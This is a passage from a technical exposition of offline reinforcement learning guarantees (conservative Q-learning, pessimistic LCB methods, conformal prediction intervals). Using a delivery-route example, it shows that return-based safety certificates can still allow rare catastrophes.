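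This is a problem for the average bound, which holds for the policy that CQL has just evaluated. In the delivery case, if the policy jumped from 50% to 90% on the shortcut, the same Q-values would overestimate its return by 0.9 × 0.375α − 0.1 × 1.5α = 0.1875α. Theorem 3.3 therefore requires the policy to change slowly. Suppose the new policy differs by at most ε from the distribution that CQL penalised, measured in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions). The estimate remains a lower bound as long as D_CQL for the penalised distribution is at least ε times that distribution's largest ratio to π̂_β. Here the condition is 0.5625 ≥ 2.5ε, so the estimate remains a lower bound for shifts of up to 0.225.

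By Theorem 3.4, CQL overestimates the behaviour policy's advantage over an alternative policy μ when α is large enough. Kumar and colleagues call this property "gap-expanding". In the example, the log's 80/20 mixture is actually 0.002 worse than an even split between the routes, but CQL estimates that it is 0.054 better. Gap expansion helps when an alternative action looks good only because the network has extrapolated badly, but it favours the logged behaviour just as much when that behaviour occasionally destroys the vehicle.

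The overall effect has a simple description, which is Theorem 3.5. Let M̂ be the environment reconstructed from the log, with the recorded frequencies as its probabilities. The policy that maximises CQL's estimated value is the one that solves

max over π of  J(π, M̂) − α/(1 − γ) × E[ D_CQL(π, π̂_β)(s) ]

with the expectation over the states that π visits in M̂. So CQL maximises expected return in the reconstructed environment, minus a charge for departing from the log. In the delivery case, let x be the share of trips on the main road. The return is 0.8924 + 0.0076x and the charge is 0.1 × 6.25(x − 0.2)². The best x is about 0.206, compared with 0.2 in the log. The learned policy wrecks the vehicle on 2.38% of trips, the drivers on 2.40%. It would switch to the main road altogether only if α were below about 0.0008.

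The charge also keeps the policy near logged behaviour when the recorded rewards are wrong, with consequences that the section on experiments takes up.

### Safe policy improvement

The guarantee that comes closest to a promise of safety is Theorem 3.6. Let π* be the policy that solves the problem above (not necessarily the optimal policy, for which the symbol stood earlier). Then π* is a "ζ-safe policy improvement" over π̂_β in the actual environment M, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ,

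J(π*, M) ≥ J(π̂_β, M) − ζ

where

ζ = 2 ( C_{r,δ}/(1 − γ) + γ R_max C_{T,δ}/(1 − γ)² ) × E[ √(|A|/|D(s)|) × √(D_CQL(π*, π̂_β)(s) + 1) ] − ( J(π*, M̂) − J(π̂_β, M̂) )

The expectation is again over the states that π* visits in M̂. |A| is the number of actions, and |D(s)| is the number of records for state s. The constants C_{r,δ} and C_{T,δ} bound the errors in the estimated rewards and transition probabilities. With high probability, the learned policy's return is at most ζ below the behaviour policy's.

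The first part of ζ accounts for sampling error. The second is the improvement that π* achieves in the reconstructed environment M̂, which is at least α/(1 − γ) times the average of D_CQL. The proof first compares the two policies in M̂, where π* does at least as well because it maximises the penalised return and the behaviour policy's penalty is zero. It then bounds how far each policy's return can differ between M̂ and M, and applying this bound to both policies gives the factor of 2. With enough data, the second part can exceed the first, making ζ negative, and the theorem then guarantees that π* improves on the behaviour policy in M.

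For the log of 200 trips, with C_{r,δ} taken from Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 0.05, the first part is about 0.296 and the second is less than 0.0001. The drivers' average return is 0.894, so the theorem guarantees an expected return of at least about 0.60.

"Safe" here refers to expected return, measured against the drivers' own behavior, including their wrecks. The drivers destroyed the vehicle on 2.4% of trips, so a policy that behaves exactly as they did meets the guarantee with ζ = 0. Likewise, if a hospital's log came from clinicians who made a fatal error once in a thousand treatments, a policy that reproduced their behavior, including the fatal errors, would also count as "safe".

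A policy that is an improvement in this sense can also wreck the vehicle more often. Suppose the shortcut gives a reward of 0.96 on arrival, for a mean return of 0.9312, and the drivers take it on only 20% of trips, wrecking the vehicle on 0.6% of all trips. Kumar and colleagues note that as the log grows, smaller values of α are enough to guarantee an improvement. Once α is at or below 0.003, the policy that CQL selects always takes the shortcut. Its expected return is 0.025 higher than the drivers', but it destroys the vehicle five times as often. Given enough data, the theorem certifies this change as an improvement because it measures improvement by expected return. Conservative safety critics apply the same regulariser, with the sign reversed, to a separate estimate of cost, so that training overestimates the danger of unfamiliar actions. They belong with the guarantees on expected cost.

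Theorem 3.6 compares CQL with the behaviour policy, whereas the theorems in the previous section compare with the best policy the data cover. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present near-optimal performance as something earlier conservative methods could not guarantee. That seems too strong. A few months before, *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gave a bound of the other kind for one form of CQL, with an extra penalty of weight α for departing from a reference policy:

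J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ O( (H⁴/α²) × ( λH² log(|F||G|/δ)/n + H C^{π*}/λ ) )

In this bound, π* is again the comparison policy, H is the number of steps, n is the size of the log, C^{π*} is a coverage coefficient and λ is the weight on the Bellman error. F and G are the families of functions the method can choose from. Setting λ proportional to √n balances the two terms, and the gap then shrinks as 1/√n. The result requires that F contain the optimal Q-function and that G contain the exact Bellman update of every member of F. It also requires the log's state frequencies at each step to follow from those at the previous step.

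### The assumptions, and how far deep networks meet them

CQL's guarantees rest on conditions that a deep implementation meets only in part.

The first condition, support, requires every action that μ can choose to occur in the log for that state, because otherwise the ratio μ/π̂_β is infinite. For simplicity, Kumar and colleagues assume that every action has a positive share in every logged state. A real log of continuous motor commands contains only one action for most states, so the condition fails almost everywhere, and the method relies on the network to generalise from similar states and actions.

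Even with full support, the value bounds cover only states in the log. Kumar and colleagues observe that training never queries the Q-function at other states, but that the deployed policy may end up in them. Two later methods address unfamiliar states. Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *COMBO*, learn a model of the environment, simulate the policy in it, and push down the Q-values of the simulated states and actions. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the values of unfamiliar states directly. Chen and colleagues explain that CQL's lower bound holds for each logged state, whereas COMBO's holds only on average over starting states, and their own only on average over a chosen distribution of states. A bound on an average over states still allows an overestimate at a dangerous state, just as a bound on an average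 over actions allows one for a dangerous action. Chen and colleagues also prove a ζ-safe improvement theorem, again in terms of return.

Theorem 3.2 yields a lower bound only if α exceeds a threshold that involves the unknown constant C and the inverse of D_CQL. For the log with 160 trips on the shortcut and 40 on the main road, the formula in the paper's appendix, with Hoeffding's constant, gives a threshold of about 0.42 for a policy that splits trips evenly. That is more than 500 times the value at which CQL would start sending every trip by the better road. As the policy approaches the logged behaviour, D_CQL goes to zero and the threshold goes to infinity. CQL applies no pessimism to the behaviour policy itself, so if the log contains fewer wrecks than usual, the estimate is too high.

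In practice, researchers do not compute this threshold. For the simulated-robot tasks, Kumar and colleagues adjust α automatically during training. It rises when the gap between the soft maximum and the logged Q-values exceeds a budget τ, and falls towards zero when the gap is smaller. They set τ to 10 for the locomotion tasks and 5 for the kitchen and robot-hand tasks. For Atari games they fixed α at 0.5, 1 or 4 depending on the dataset. Kim and Oh describe CQL's performance as highly sensitive to α. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) criticises CQL for penalising too much, both inside and outside the data, and much of the later work aims to reduce the underestimate. Zhang and colleagues do this by raising the Q-values of logged actions even further, which tightens the average bound but increases the overestimate for common actions.

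To meet the condition that the policy change slowly, Kumar and colleagues set its learning rate to 0.00003, a tenth of the Q-function's, or to 0.0001 in some tasks. This makes large policy changes less likely, but it doesn't establish that the inequality in Theorem 3.3 holds at any given step.

The last assumption is that the Q-function can take the exact values the derivation requires. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to Q-functions that are linear in known features, but there it holds only on average over the logged states, and α must also be large enough to offset the error of the linear fit. They also extend it to neural networks trained with a single small gradient step per round, using the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats a very wide network as linear in its parameters. They leave a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work.

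They tested the bound on three datasets for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by subtracting the learned policy's actual discounted return from the value the network predicted, averaged over logged states. For CQL the differences were −43, −11 and −7, so the predictions were too low, as intended. For version (1) they were −151, −23 and −157. Taking the minimum of several Q-networks, a common remedy for overestimation, produced values that were too high by thousands at best and by trillions at worst. This is good evidence that CQL's bound on the average can hold in a deep network. The test did not cover the estimates for single actions, which the theory allows to be too high.

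## How can a policy inside the guarantee still cause a catastrophe?

The lower-confidence-bound (LCB) algorithm's scores are valid lower bounds for every action, whereas CQL's bound holds only on average over actions. But each LCB score still bounds the average return over all trips, including those that end in a wreck, and the two-route example shows how dangerous a route with a good average can be.

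With 100 trips on each route and δ = 0.05, the two penalties are equal, so the algorithm picks the route with the higher recorded average. The main road's average is 0.752 in every log. If k of the 100 shortcut trips ended in a wreck, the shortcut's average is 0.92 × (100 − k)/100, which falls by 0.0092 with each wreck.

| Wrecks in 100 shortcut trips | Probability of such a log | Shortcut's average | Shortcut's score | Algorithm's choice |
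|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 0.9200 | 0.772 | shortcut |
| 1 | 14.7% | 0.9108 | 0.763 | shortcut |
| 2 | 22.5% | 0.9016 | 0.754 | shortcut |
| 3 | 22.7% | 0.8924 | 0.744 | main road |
| 4 or more | 35.3% | at most 0.8832 | at most 0.735 | main road |

The algorithm therefore picks the shortcut for about 42% of logs. (The match with the certified gap of 0.42 is a coincidence.) When it does, the learned policy's expected return is 0.0076 below the best possible, far inside the certified gap, but the policy destroys the vehicle on 3% of trips. A vehicle that follows this policy has just under a 50% chance of surviving 23 trips.

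The guarantee holds for all of these logs. The shortcut's recorded average is at most 0.028 above its true mean of 0.8924, and the penalty allows for errors of up to 0.148, so the inequality behind the proof is satisfied.

The gap is small because it combines a loss and a gain:

0.0076 = 0.03 × 0.90 − 0.97 × 0.02

The 3% of trips that end in a wreck each lose the 0.90 that the main road would have earned, which lowers the average return by 0.027. The other 97% each earn 0.02 more than the main road, which raises the average by 0.0194. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) notes that the existing sample-size analyses depend on returns being sums and on the linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. They therefore do not carry over directly to the paper's objective, which gives low returns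 extra weight.

### The best policy may take the risk

Suppose an accident destroys the vehicle on 0.1% of shortcut trips. The shortcut's expected return is 0.999 × 0.92 ≈ 0.919, compared with 0.900 for the main road. The optimal policy takes the shortcut, so a learner that also takes it has a suboptimality gap of zero, even though it wrecks one vehicle per thousand trips on average. With 100 trips on each route, LCB picks the shortcut in all but about 0.015% of logs, and more data would make that choice even more likely. Given enough data, LCB will almost always pick the shortcut at any wreck rate below 2.17%, where the two routes have equal expected returns.

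Jin and colleagues call the policy their method learns the "best effort" among all policies, given the log, and they measure "best" by expected return. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls earlier offline algorithms risk-neutral because they consider only average performance.

Choosing a safe comparison policy does not ensure that the learned policy is safe. LCB's bound holds for any comparison action that the log covers, so the main road can serve as the comparison even when it is not optimal. The bound then limits how far the learned policy's return can fall below the main road's 0.90. The shortcut's return is above 0.90, so the learned policy can take the shortcut and still satisfy the bound.

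### A rare wreck costs little on average

When the main road is optimal, the shortcut counts as a mistake under the guarantee, but a small one. Its gap is 0.92q − 0.02, where q is the wreck rate, so a certified gap of 0.42 is compatible with wreck rates of up to 47%. In practice, LCB would reject such a route because the log would contain dozens of wrecks, but someone with only the certified figure could not rule it out.

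More data tightens the certificate slowly. Excluding the shortcut with its 3% wreck rate takes the 607,000 trips calculated earlier. If the rate were 2.2%, or one trip in 45, the same calculation would give about 600 million trips. The probability of catastrophe would be only slightly lower, but the gap in return would be about 30 times smaller, at 0.00024, because the gains from faster trips would offset nearly all the losses from wrecks.

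Errors in estimated values shrink in a similar way when a method uses function approximation. Jiang and Xie prove an identity for the return that an estimated Q-function f predicts for a policy π:

J_f(π) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ]

The error in the predicted return J_f(π) depends on the average of the one-step errors f − T^π f, where T^π f is the result of applying one step of the Q-value recursion to f. The average is weighted by d^π, the discounted share of time that π spends on each state-action pair. Because the errors keep their signs, they can cancel. Suppose f has an error of +1 in a hazardous state where the policy spends 0.1% of its time. An error of about −0.001 everywhere else cancels it, so the predicted return is correct even though f badly overestimates the value of the hazardous state. Jiang and Xie also point out that the weakest data coverage they consider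 is enough for an accurate estimate of the true return J(π), but not for f to have the right shape across states.

### The log may contain no wreck

Most of the logs that lead to the shortcut contain one or two wrecks, but the recorded average is high enough to outweigh them. About one log in 21 contains no wrecks, and every shortcut trip recorded in those logs earned 0.92. Penalties that depend on the variance, like those of Yin and Wang, don't help in these logs because the recorded variance is zero on both routes. CQL's correction can't reflect the danger either, because it depends only on how often the drivers took each route.

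The rarer the catastrophe, the more likely a log is to contain no example of it. If 0.1% of shortcut trips end in a wreck, about 90% of logs with 100 shortcut trips contain no wreck, and so do 37% of logs with 1,000. This is the hardest of the problems described here because no method can solve it without information from outside the log. The proof is in the section on what a fixed dataset can certify.

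*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that "rare but critical outcomes" can go ignored in random environments. To address this, it combines CQL with an estimate of the whole distribution of returns. This estimate can preserve a recorded catastrophe that an average would hide, but it cannot do so if the data contains no catastrophes.

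### When pessimism chooses the dangerous route

When the log contains more trips on one route than on the other, the penalties no longer cancel, and LCB can choose a different route from a naive learner. The table again uses δ = 0.05.

| Log | Shortcut's score | Main road's score | Naive choice | LCB choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 shortcut trips (27 wrecks), 100 main-road trips | 0.892 − 0.049 = 0.843 | 0.900 − 0.148 = 0.752 | main road | shortcut |
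| 100 shortcut trips (no wrecks), 900 main-road trips | 0.920 − 0.148 = 0.772 | 0.900 − 0.049 = 0.851 | shortcut | main road |
| 4 shortcut trips (no wrecks), 100 main-road trips | 0.920 − 0.740 = 0.180 | 0.900 − 0.148 = 0.752 | shortcut | main road |

In the first log, the naive learner correctly picks the main road, while the pessimistic learner picks the shortcut. The log records all the wrecks, and their frequency matches the true rate. But it has nine times as many trips on the shortcut as on the main road, so the shortcut's penalty is only a third as large. This smaller penalty outweighs the main road's slightly higher average. LCB would still pick the shortcut if the log contained 116 wrecks in the 900 shortcut trips, a rate of almost 13%.

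The guarantee holds here too. It depends on the expected number of logged trips on the better route, which is again 100, so the certified gap is still 0.42. More data in the same proportions would eventually correct the choice. If the recorded averages match the true ones, this takes about 16,900 trips on the main road and nine times as many on the shortcut, about 4,550 of which end in a wreck.

Rashidinejad and colleagues show the same mechanism in a bandit. The best action makes up a sixth of the log and has a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while the other action always has a reward slightly below 1/2. If the gap is small enough for the size of the log, LCB picks the worse action at least half the time, provided the log contains roughly the expected number of trials of each. The familiar action in their bandit has a constant reward, while the familiar route in the delivery log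 sometimes destroys the vehicle, but this difference does not affect the penalty.

As the penalty's weight goes to infinity, LCB turns into a rule that picks the most frequent action in the log. Requiring more confidence makes the penalty heavier, which makes the problem worse in the first log of the table. Lowering δ to 0.0001 increases the shortcut's lead from 0.09 to 0.15, and no δ up to 1 puts the main road ahead.

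In the second log, the same tendency protects the vehicle. The drivers mostly took the main road, so LCB stays on it even though all 100 shortcut trips ended safely. Pessimism favors actions the log covers well, which makes the policy safer if the drivers usually behaved safely and can make it more dangerous if they didn't.

### Unfamiliar actions and familiar ones

In the third log in the table, the shortcut has a 3% wreck rate and only four recorded trips. There is an 89% chance that all four are clean, in which case the naive learner picks the shortcut. Pessimism prevents this, because LCB gives the shortcut a penalty of 0.74 and rejects it however the four trips turned out. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as avoiding the regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value there might be high.

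A neural network may overrate a frozen river crossing that no driver in the log ever tried. Pessimism guards against that kind of catastrophe as long as the log covers another action in that state well. If every action in a state is unfamiliar, pessimistic value iteration may cut all their scores to 0, so the scores can't be used to choose between them.

The protection ends once an action has enough trials. With 100 trips on the main road, 78 clean trips on the shortcut are enough for LCB to choose it. A route with a 3% wreck rate produces 78 clean trips in a row about 9% of the time, compared with about 92% for a route with a 0.1% rate. Further clean trips strengthen the case for the shortcut.

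The penalty measures only epistemic uncertainty about average return, meaning uncertainty that more data would remove. It does not measure aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much data one has. Pessimism therefore guards against catastrophes from actions the data covers poorly, but it offers no comparable protection against rare catastrophes from actions the data covers well.

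### Is the reward to blame?

A natural objection is that the example's reward is badly specified, because the operator scored a wreck at 0, the same as a failed delivery. If a wreck is worse, the operator should score it lower, and a method that maximises expected return will then avoid it.

Much of the reply is correct. When the log has 100 trips on each route, scoring a wreck at −1.1 makes LCB reject the shortcut after a single recorded wreck, which cuts the share of logs in which it picks the shortcut from 42% to under 5%. The example also hides part of the harm of a wreck by starting each episode with a working vehicle, so losing a vehicle never reduces the return of later trips. If one episode covered 100 trips by one vehicle with no replacement, the main road would earn 90 in total and the shortcut only about 28.

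If the operator still prefers the shortcut with a 0.1% wreck rate after careful thought, the learned policy does what the operator wanted. Transport always involves some risk, and accepting a small one for faster delivery can be reasonable. But then the reward determines how much risk is acceptable, and the guarantee on return adds no further limit. The section on turning a return gap into a bound on catastrophe discusses how large a penalty would have to be to provide such a limit.

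Giving a wreck a very low score does not help if the log contains no wrecks. The average includes only logged outcomes, so the shortcut's recorded average stays at 0.92 even if a wreck scores minus one million.

Giving a wreck a worse score also does not help with the log of 900 shortcut trips and 100 main-road trips. LCB's analysis requires rewards between 0 and 1, so if a wreck scores −W, the operator has to rescale all returns by adding W and dividing by W + 1. On the new scale, the shortcut's average is (0.0076 + 0.03W)/(W + 1) below the main road's. This gap is less than 0.03 for every W, while the main road's penalty is still 0.099 larger than the shortcut's. LCB therefore keeps choosing the shortcut however badly a wreck scores, because 100 clean trips on the main road are too few for its crude penalty to rule out rare wrecks there as well.

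An experiment in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) suggests that a conservative method can take a risk even when avoiding it gives a higher average return. A simulated point moves across a square toward a goal, and the direct route may cross a circular region where each step has a 10% chance of a penalty of −50. The penalty only stands in for a catastrophe because it does not end the episode, but it is part of the reward and is large compared with the usual return of about −4. The training data came from an agent that maximised the average return and often crossed the region.

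In 100 test episodes, CQL's policies spent 93 time steps in the region, almost the same as the 94 of the agent that supplied the data. Ma and colleagues also trained their own method to maximise the average return over the worst tenth of episodes, and its policies never entered the region. These policies also had a better overall average return, which is the quantity CQL is designed to maximise, at −6.05 against −7.51 for CQL, although the results varied noticeably between the five training runs (standard deviations of 0.42 and 1.05). Ma and colleagues suggest that the average is very sensitive to outliers that the training data may not contain. When they trained their method to maximise the overall average instead, it spent 108 steps in the region and its average return was −8.60.

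## Does the confidence level limit how often catastrophes happen?

The guarantees on return hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", where the probability is over the random collection of the log. Suppose many operators each collect a log in the same way, run the same algorithm on it and deploy the resulting policy. With δ = 0.05, the policy's suboptimality gap stays within the bound for at least 95% of the operators. This does not mean that 95% of trips will go well. Jin and colleagues define their failure probability ξ, which corresponds to δ, under P_D, the distribution of the data-collecting process.

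In the delivery example, the error bounds behind the proof hold for practically every log. With 100 trips on each route, an estimate falls outside its error bound only if 20 or more shortcut trips end in a wreck, which happens in fewer than one log in ten billion. The bounds hold for all of the 42% of logs that lead LCB to pick the shortcut.

### One log, many trips

The guarantee limits how far the average return can fall short only if the draw of the dataset is good. Otherwise it gives no limit, and the policy might wreck the vehicle on every trip. The operator trains the policy once and then keeps it, so a bad draw affects every later trip.

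One bound can cover both sources of risk. Suppose that on every good draw the learned policy's catastrophe probability is at most p. (The guarantee on return does not supply such a p by itself; the next section examines when one can derive it.) For T trips:

1. A bad draw has probability at most δ. In that case, assume the worst, that a catastrophe is certain.
2. On a good draw, each trip avoids a catastrophe with probability at least 1 − p. If the trips are independent once the policy is fixed, all T of them avoid one with probability at least (1 − p)^T.
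3. Weighting the two cases gives

Pr(at least one catastrophe in T trips) ≤ δ + (1 − δ)(1 − (1 − p)^T)

With δ = 0.05, p = 0.0001 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.632 ≈ 0.65. A policy with 95% confidence and a one-in-ten-thousand risk per trip may therefore be more likely than not to cause a catastrophe over its working life. The table shows the bound for 10,000 trips with smaller values of δ or p.

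| Failure probability δ | Catastrophe probability per trip p | Bound for 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.65 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.000001 | 0.059 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.010 |

The bound counts δ once and p once for every trip. With the original values, the bound for a single trip is 0.0501, almost all of it from δ. The p term equals δ after about 540 trips and is larger from then on.

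The average number of catastrophes, by contrast, is at most T(δ + (1 − δ)p). This is about 501 at the original values, and 500 of those come from the 5% chance of a policy that wrecks the vehicle every time. An operator would ground the fleet long before 10,000 wrecks, but only after the first few. With δ at one in a million, this bound falls to about 1.

Step 2 also assumes that the environment does not change after deployment. If trips share a cause of accidents, such as a week of ice, they are not independent, and the safe replacement for 1 − (1 − p)^T is Tp, which holds without independence. At the original values Tp equals 1, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

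### Confidence is cheap

Lowering δ costs little. In the bandit bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues, with C* = 2, two actions and 20,000 records, the certified gap is about 0.042 at δ = 0.05 and about 0.078 at δ = 0.000001. The allowed failure probability is 50,000 times smaller, and the gap has not even doubled. Keeping the gap at 0.042 would take about 69,000 records instead of 20,000. (Their theorem holds with probability 1 − 2δ, so the chance of a bad draw in the combined bound would be twice the δ entered here.)

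Large estimation errors are exponentially unlikely, so δ enters the penalty only through the square root of a logarithm. In pessimistic value iteration for linear problems, the penalty is likewise proportional to √log(2dHK/ξ). With d = 10 features, H = 20 steps and K = 1,000 logged episodes, lowering the failure probability ξ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the penalty by about 30%.

However, this extra confidence doesn't change p in the delivery example. The two routes' penalties are equal at every δ, so LCB picks the shortcut just as often.

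### Averages over logs

Some theorems have no confidence level in their statement. The averaged bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues limits

E_D[ J(π*) − J(π̂) ]

where E_D averages over logs. For N = 20,000 the bound comes to about 0.067, with the bad draws included.

The high-probability form doesn't limit the size of the gap on bad draws, and the operator can't tell whether a given log is a bad draw, because that depends on the true rewards and transition probabilities. The averaged form counts the bad draws but doesn't show how the loss is spread across logs. An average gap of 0.067 could mean a gap of 0.067 on every log, or a gap of 1 on 6.7% of logs and none on the rest. The average alone guarantees only that the gap is below 0.67 on at least 90% of logs, whereas the high-probability form gives a bound of 0.042 for the same share.

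The spread matters because an operator has only one log. In the delivery example, the catastrophe probability averaged over logs is 0.42 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0126 per trip, but no operator faces that risk. About 42% of operators have a policy that wrecks the vehicle on 3% of trips, and the others never wreck a vehicle. Over 100 trips, about 40% of operators lose at least one vehicle. If each trip instead used a policy learned from a fresh log, 72% would, with the same average number of wrecks. A bound on the average risk p̄ can still be used for a long deployment, since 1 − (1 − p̄)^T never understates the chance of at least one catastrophe, but an operator can't use it to find out which group they are in.

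The two forms are easy to mix up because they can share the same notation. Jin and colleagues write SubOpt for the gap of one particular policy, while Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, use it for the gap averaged over logs. Both papers define the term clearly, but someone who compares only the theorems could mistake the second kind of result, which has no δ, for a statement about every log.

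### Prediction intervals for a single episode

A different line of work gives guarantees about individual outcomes. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, distinguish a confidence interval, which aims to contain the mean return, from a prediction interval, which aims to contain the return of one new episode. They build the second kind with conformal prediction. This method holds back part of the data, scores each held-back record by how far its outcome lies from a prediction, and sets the interval's width from a high quantile of these scores. If the new case is exchangeable with the held-back ones, meaning that any order of the cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank among them. The interval therefore contains the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution of outcomes. (This α is the allowed miss rate.)

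The new policy chooses actions in different proportions from the log, which breaks exchangeability. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by subsampling the log. For each record, they draw an action from an auxiliary policy that is proportional to the new policy's probability divided by the behaviour policy's, and keep the record if the two actions match. Suppose the drivers split their trips 80/20 between two actions and the new policy splits them 50/50. The auxiliary policy then draws the common action 20% of the time and the rare one 80%, so the kept records are split 50/50. Drawing from the new policy itself would leave them split 80/20. Further weights correct for the change this selection causes in the mix of starting states. The coverage is exact for a log of any size if the behaviour policy is known, but holds only in the limit of large logs if it has to be estimated.

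Suppose an operator has a log of 100 shortcut trips and wants a lower limit on the return of one such trip. At 95% coverage, a one-sided version of the rule takes the fifth-lowest recorded return. If the log contains three wrecks, this is 0.92, the return of a trip without an accident. The statement "the return will be at least 0.92" is correct for 97% of trips, which meets the 95% target even though the statement is false for every wreck. A prediction interval can exclude any catastrophe that is rarer than its allowed miss rate.

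At 99% coverage, the rule sets the limit at the lowest recorded return, which is 0 for the 95% of logs that contain a wreck and 0.92 for the others. Averaged over logs, the limit holds for about 99.9% of trips. But if an operator's log contains no wrecks, the limit fails on 3% of trips, three times the allowed rate, for as long as the operator relies on it. The 99% is a probability over the log and the new trip together, as in the averaged bounds on return.

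Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, separate the two sources of chance. Their interval C, computed from a log D, satisfies

Pr_D[ Pr( R ∈ C | D ) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where R is the reward of the new case. The inner probability ranges over new cases with the log fixed, and the outer one over logs. This has the same structure as the combined bound for T trips, with ε in the role of p. If C excludes every catastrophic outcome, the policy's catastrophe probability is at most ε on all but a fraction δ of logs.

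Such an interval can require a lot of data. When M held-back records are available and (1 − ε)^M is greater than δ, the method returns an infinite interval, which excludes nothing. For example, 100 records are too few for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A finite interval for ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05 takes about 30,000 records. Lowering δ to one in a million raises this to about 138,000. Lowering ε to one in a million instead raises it to about 3 million. In simulations by Wan and colleagues with ε = 0.2, the intervals grew only moderately as δ fell from 0.5 to 0.01.

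If the behaviour policy is unknown, the miss rate can exceed ε by up to the average error in the estimated ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. An average error of 0.01 is minor when ε is 0.2, but it is a hundred times ε when ε is 0.0001.

Those results cover problems with one decision. In longer episodes, the ratios for the individual steps multiply. If the drivers chose between two actions at random at each of ten steps and the new policy always makes one particular choice, only about one logged episode in 1,024 matches it throughout. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the product by using only a few recorded steps at a time and drawing the rest of the return from a learned model of its distribution. The guarantee is asymptotic and weakens as the model's error grows. The method therefore accounts for a catastrophe after the recorded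 steps only if the model assigns it some probability, and a model trained on a log without catastrophes may assign it none.

### When the log also chooses the policy

Standard conformal guarantees hold for a policy chosen independently of the held-back data. Suppose thirty routes are all as dangerous as the shortcut, the log contains 100 trips on each, and the learner picks the route with the best record. That record has about a 77% chance of containing no wreck, in which case the 99% limit for the chosen route is 0.92. Overall, the limit's actual coverage is about 97.7% instead of 99%. An operator can prevent this by learning the policy from one part of the log and computing the interval from the rest, though each step then has less data.

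*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a guarantee that accounts for how the policy is chosen. It starts with a reference policy whose risk is already acceptable and a new policy optimised for reward. A threshold β caps how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the reference policy. The algorithm raises β step by step and stops before the estimated rate of violations exceeds a limit α. The estimate reweights the reference policy's data and counts the next case as the worst possible. If a violation means a catastrophe, the guarantee limits the average over logs of p(π̂), the learned policy's probability of catastrophe.

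Prinster and colleagues state that their guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration data, and is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular situation. The limit also includes a margin that grows with how much β would change if one calibration record were replaced. For small α, this margin is roughly the relative change in β, so an average change of 1% adds about 0.01 to the limit.

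The experiments used loose limits. In a task that involved designing sequences under a constraint, more than 80% of the proposed sequences eventually violated the constraint without control. Limits above 0.6 slightly improved the results, probably because fewer trials were wasted. A limit of 0.0001 would be much stricter. Even if all records had equal weight, the allowance for the next case would be 1/(n + 1) with n calibration records, so the algorithm would need at least 9,999 records without a single violation.

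## When can a return gap be turned into a bound on the probability of catastrophe?

The bound for T trips in the previous section needs a catastrophe probability p that holds on every good draw of the log. A guarantee on return can supply one, provided that a catastrophe costs return. Suppose every episode with a catastrophe returns at most L and every other episode returns at most U, where L is smaller than U. The expected return is a weighted average over the two kinds of episode, so

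J(π) ≤ p(π) L + (1 − p(π)) U = U − p(π)(U − L)

If the learned policy's suboptimality gap is at most ε, then J(π̂) is at least J(π*) − ε. Putting this into the inequality and solving for p gives

p(π̂) ≤ (U − J(π*) + ε) / (U − L)

In the delivery example, U is 0.92, L is 0 and J(π*) is 0.90. A policy that always takes the shortcut has a true gap of 0.0076, so the formula gives a bound of (0.02 + 0.0076)/0.92 = 3%. This equals the policy's wreck rate because every shortcut trip returns either 0 or 0.92. With the certified gap of 0.42, the bound is about 48%.

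The derivation doesn't depend on the algorithm, so it works for any guarantee on return. For conservative Q-learning, the behaviour policy replaces π* and ζ replaces ε. With the log of 160 shortcut trips and 40 main-road trips, the bound on the probability of catastrophe is about 35%, while the drivers wrecked the vehicle on 2.4% of trips.

An operator usually doesn't know J(π*), but can use an LCB method's score for the chosen route instead. This score is a lower bound on the route's expected return, so p is at most (U − score)/(U − L). The main road scores 0.752 in every log, so the winning score is at least 0.752 and the bound is at most 18%. The bound holds for 95% of logs, including those with no recorded wreck, because L comes from the operator's knowledge of the reward.

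The operator must be sure that a catastrophe lowers the return. If the vehicle receives its payment on delivery and crashes on the way back, L equals U and the gap gives no bound on p.

### What more data cannot remove

The bound is the sum of two terms, (U − J(π*))/(U − L) and ε/(U − L). More data shrinks only the second. In the delivery example the first term is 0.02/0.92, or 2.17%. A policy that wrecks the vehicle on 2.17% of trips and earns 0.92 on the rest has an expected return of 0.90, the same as the main road, so a guarantee on expected return can't be used to distinguish the two. No tighter bound can therefore be derived from U, L, J(π*) and ε alone.

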